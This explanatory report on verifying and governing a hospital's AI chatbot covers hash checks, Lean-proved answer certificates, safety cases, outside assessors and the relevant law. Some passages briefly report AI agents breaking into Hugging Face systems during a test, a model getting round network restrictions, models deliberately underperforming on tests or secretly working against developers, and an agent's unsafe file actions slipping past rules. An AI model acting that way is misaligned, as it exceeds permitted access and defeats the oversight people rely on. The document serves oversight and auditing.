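A company that runs a model over the internet can replace it with another under the same name, so the hospital also needs to know its patients are talking to the version the auditor tested. If the hospital holds the weights, it can check this easily with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing even one weight produces a different code. The auditor publishes the code for the audited file, and the hospital computes the code for its own copy and compares the two. It should do the same for the system prompt, the filter and the sampling settings, which also affect the answers.

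When the company hosts the model, the hospital sees only what the company sends. The company could report the right code while running different weights. Some processors can sign a statement of which program and data they have loaded, and the hospital could check that signature. The hospital would still have to trust the processor's maker, and someone would have to confirm that the loaded program uses those weights to answer patients.

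An auditor can also compare the deployed model's behaviour with that of the audited model to check whether the company has replaced it. Suppose the audited model refers a certain question to a clinician 90% of the time, and a replacement does so 80% of the time. If the auditor asks the question 400 times, the audited model should make about 360 referrals, give or take 12, so a count near 320 would reveal the change. The auditor's questions have to stay secret, or the company could send them to the audited model and everything else to the replacement. Even then, a match is weak evidence that the model is unchanged, because a small update might not alter the answers to any of the auditor's questions.

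### Proving the computation around the answer

A hospital could also attach evidence to each answer. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes certificates written in Lean 4, a programming language with a small core program, the kernel, that checks mathematical proofs. An outsider can check a certificate without seeing the model's weights or prompts and without rerunning the model.

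Koomullil distinguishes semantic verification from computational verification. Semantic verification would show that a diagnosis is right or a legal brief is sound. It would require a mathematical description of medicine or law, and he does not attempt it. All his certificates are computational: they show that a calculation on the model's output followed a stated rule, for example when calculating that supported claims make up exactly 82.3% of an answer.

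The most relevant one for the hospital compares an answer with documents that the system has retrieved. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a weight. Another model scores how strongly the documents support each claim and how strongly they contradict it. A program then puts the claim into one of four groups: supported, contradicted, contested if the documents do both, and unknown if they do neither. If W stands for a group's share of the total weight, the system releases the answer only if

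W_supported ≥ θ_e and W_contradicted + W_contested ≤ θ_r,

where the user chooses the two thresholds.

Lean can prove that the program applied this rule correctly to the scores, but not that the scores are right. Koomullil calls such inputs oracles and lists five that no proof can remove, including the splitting of the answer and the comparison with the documents. The certificate lists each oracle it depends on, so an auditor knows which judgements need separate evidence. He recommends monthly tests of the model that compares claims with documents, and another test whenever that model or the document collection changes.

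Each answer would come with an "Assurance Card", a record that carries one of four verdicts:

- Certified: every required check passed.
- Partial: the system releases the answer but lists checks that it did not complete.
- Residue: the full answer failed, so the system releases the largest part that passes.
- Abstain: the system releases nothing and gives the reasons.

In Koomullil's medical example, a clinician asks whether a 62-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat and poor kidney function can take a certain type of blood thinner. The answer contains twelve claims, one of which is that the patient's kidney function is within the range for the drug apixaban. The drug label contradicts that claim, which carries 8% of the weight. This exceeds the 5% limit, so the system withholds the full answer. It then drops the claim and releases the other eleven with the verdict Residue. The example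 uses invented numbers to show how the card works and does not describe a system in use.

Deleting a false claim can also be dangerous, because deletion does not add a warning the patient may need. The example's final text warns that standard dosing is outside the label for this patient, but that warning must have been among the other eleven claims or come from a separate step. In the hospital's service, an answer might contain the claims "the adult dose is two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day" and "your cold remedy contains no paracetamol". If the second is false and the system deletes it, every remaining claim is supported, but the patient gets no warning about the remedy and could take an overdose.

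The rule also becomes weaker as answers get longer. In an answer with 25 claims of equal weight, a single contradicted claim makes up 4%, so the answer would pass the 5% limit. Koomullil suggests a stricter limit of 1% for clinical use, which would reject this answer but could still allow one dangerous claim in an answer with 100 claims. The hospital could instead reject any answer in which the documents contradict a claim about a dose or a combination of medicines, however little weight that claim has.

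### Which parts Lean has checked

Koomullil's software contains 22 types of certificate, all of which compile in Lean. The compiled parts include the release rule, the procedure for finding the largest acceptable part of an answer, and rules for the actions of AI agents. He audited 46 definitions and theorems to see which assumptions they depend on. Seventeen need no axioms, and the other 29 rely on Lean's standard axioms, further assumptions that he declares, or both. None uses "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a statement without a proof.

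Koomullil has written the definition of the Assurance Card in Lean's notation but has not yet compiled it, so Lean has not checked it. Another theorem concerns how small changes to the input spread through a chain of processing steps. Lean has checked it for two steps, but the version for longer chains exists only on paper.

Even a compiled card would guarantee less than its verdicts suggest. The consistency check accepts the verdict Certified only if no claim is contradicted, but it does not check whether claims are contested, whether the card has expired or whether its hash matches the underlying certificates. Koomullil leaves these checks to a separate policy that each user writes. A hospital that read only the word "Certified" could therefore be relying on an expired card or contested claims. The card also has a field for a hash of the model version, which records the model the provider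 says it used. This is useful for tracing an incident later but does not prove that the provider used that model.

Koomullil inserted one false claim into each of 264 answers to general-knowledge questions, and the system blocked all 264. It also blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers when it required support for at least half of an answer's weight, and 22.7% when it required support for 90%. He suggests requiring 95% for clinical use, so a hospital should expect the system to block many correct answers. The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5 both compared the claims with the documents and was one of three models that decided which false claims were clear enough to include in the test. The three models agreed unanimously on almost 94% of their decisions, so the test consisted largely of contradictions that GPT-5 had already recognised.

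A second experiment shows how incomplete rules can let unsafe actions through. Koomullil gave an agent's file system 18 unsafe instructions, such as opening a password file or deleting someone else's documents. The Lean-checked rules blocked 12 and a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of six legitimate instructions to delete files or take other destructive actions. Of the six unsafe instructions that the Lean-checked rules allowed, five were deletions within a permitted budget, and one moved a recent file because the rule for moving files did not check the date. The proof that every permitted action obeyed the rules still held, because these six actions broke none of them. The log showed exactly which rules needed work, which is an advantage over a filter that fails without explanation.

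Koomullil also tested the numerical vectors that many systems use to find relevant documents. Changing a text's meaning should move its vector further than rewording it does. This was true for 98 to 100% of long paragraphs, but for only 20 to 30% of short questions that he chose to be difficult. Patients mostly ask short questions, so the hospital should run this test on its own patients' questions before relying on document retrieval.

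### Safety cases before training continues

AI developers first discussed safety cases mainly as a way to justify releasing a model. In 2024, Anthropic sketched some for a hypothetical model that might be able to help cause a catastrophe and might deliberately underperform on tests. In 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to training, after its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

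OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

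Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The documentation has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model. Someone outside the team that wrote the documentation then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. A senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could undermine the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

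The people who write safety cases usually want the project to go ahead, a common weakness that the dissenting report addresses. The last rule requires action if the safety case becomes false. The hospital could adopt both. A pharmacist who had no part in building the service could write the dissent, and the safety case could list events that close the service until someone has reviewed it, such as a new model version or the filter removing an overdose warning.

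OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but neither internal use nor public release (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, 2026). A hospital therefore could not cite a safety case written under them as evidence about advice to patients. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), calls the full version of the guidelines a good list of aims that would be far ahead of current practice. But he doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

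By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that OpenAI can now stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that it halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got round network restrictions in September. Such records are useful evidence for a safety case because they show whether staff can and will stop a model when something goes wrong.

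### The criticism from York

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In their view, most work on AI safety cases relies on tests of a finished model that found no dangerous behaviour. They write that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes did not crash. A safety case should therefore begin with the design and continue until the system is taken out of service. Without a record of how developers identified and reduced each risk, it can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

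They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, such as pretraining, because a decision at one stage can create a risk at another. For the hospital, the choice of preference data affects how flattering the model is, which affects whether it corrects a patient who has misunderstood a dose. A pretraining case and a deployment case could each look complete even if neither covered this connection.

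OpenAI's guidelines address part of the criticism by moving the safety case into development and requiring someone to challenge it. But they still concentrate on a single stage, and the reviews OpenAI added later do not by themselves join the stages into one argument.

The comparison with aircraft also has limits. Engineers can often predict from a design how a wing will behave under load, but nobody can yet predict from a training plan how a language model will answer a question about paracetamol. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished system than one for an aircraft does. Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that formal methods will cope with general-purpose neural networks, since people have long questioned the use of these methods even for more modest software. Researchers have obtained useful proofs only for small networks and single layers,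 which supports their doubt.

Some AI safety researchers reject safety cases for a different reason. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. This answers the complaint about neglecting evidence, but a team that has to argue for safety may still look harder for reassuring results than for worrying ones. The dissenting report partly remedies this, provided its author has the same access to data as the training team.

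The main lesson of the York criticism for the hospital is to ask for the model's history as well as its test results. That history includes the preference data the developer removed, the probes it used in training and the number of versions it tested.

### What outside assessors can examine

An outside assessor can test the claims in a safety case. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward this behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

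These claims depend on one another, as the claims in a good safety case should. The absence of known attempts is much more reassuring if monitors could detect the reasoning; otherwise, it is weak evidence.

Transluce will have access to safety-case documents and will assess how good and complete OpenAI's alignment tests are. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a company that helps repair a model is poorly placed to judge it independently afterwards.

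The agreements limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to Mowshowitz, the access also falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, and none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. This last gap is serious because a safety case may state that a senior leader can veto a training run, but an assessor who sees only models and test results cannot find out whether any leader has felt free to use it.

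### What the law asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the news site TensorFeed. As signed, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the role of outside evaluators. It does not require an independent audit, interpretability or formal proofs. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gave bad advice about paracetamol to one patient at a time would fall outside this definition, however many patients it harmed in total.

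The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. For the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Article 55 requires developers to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. It specifically requires adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make the model misbehave, but mentions neither interpretability nor proof. For high-risk systems, which include some medical software, the Act also requires that users be able to interpret the output. A developer could meet that requirement with clear instructions and documentation, without explaining the model's internal activations.

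On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that relates its safety practices to the California law and the European code of practice for general-purpose models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under the European rules, OpenAI commits to reviewing its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if connecting the model to other software increases the risk. These commitments address the problem of evidence going out of date, but a revised report on catastrophic misuse need not cover drug doses.

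OpenAI itself wants Congress to go further. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities. Such rules would still focus on what the most powerful models could do, while the danger in the hospital's service comes from an ordinary mistake that any model could make.

The hospital will therefore have to secure much of the evidence through its contract with the developer. It could require notice before any change to the model, the right to repeat the pharmacists' test on each new version, and access to the labelled answers behind every figure in the safety case. It should also require the option to stay on the old version until the new one passes, because testing is of little use if the developer has already switched the model.
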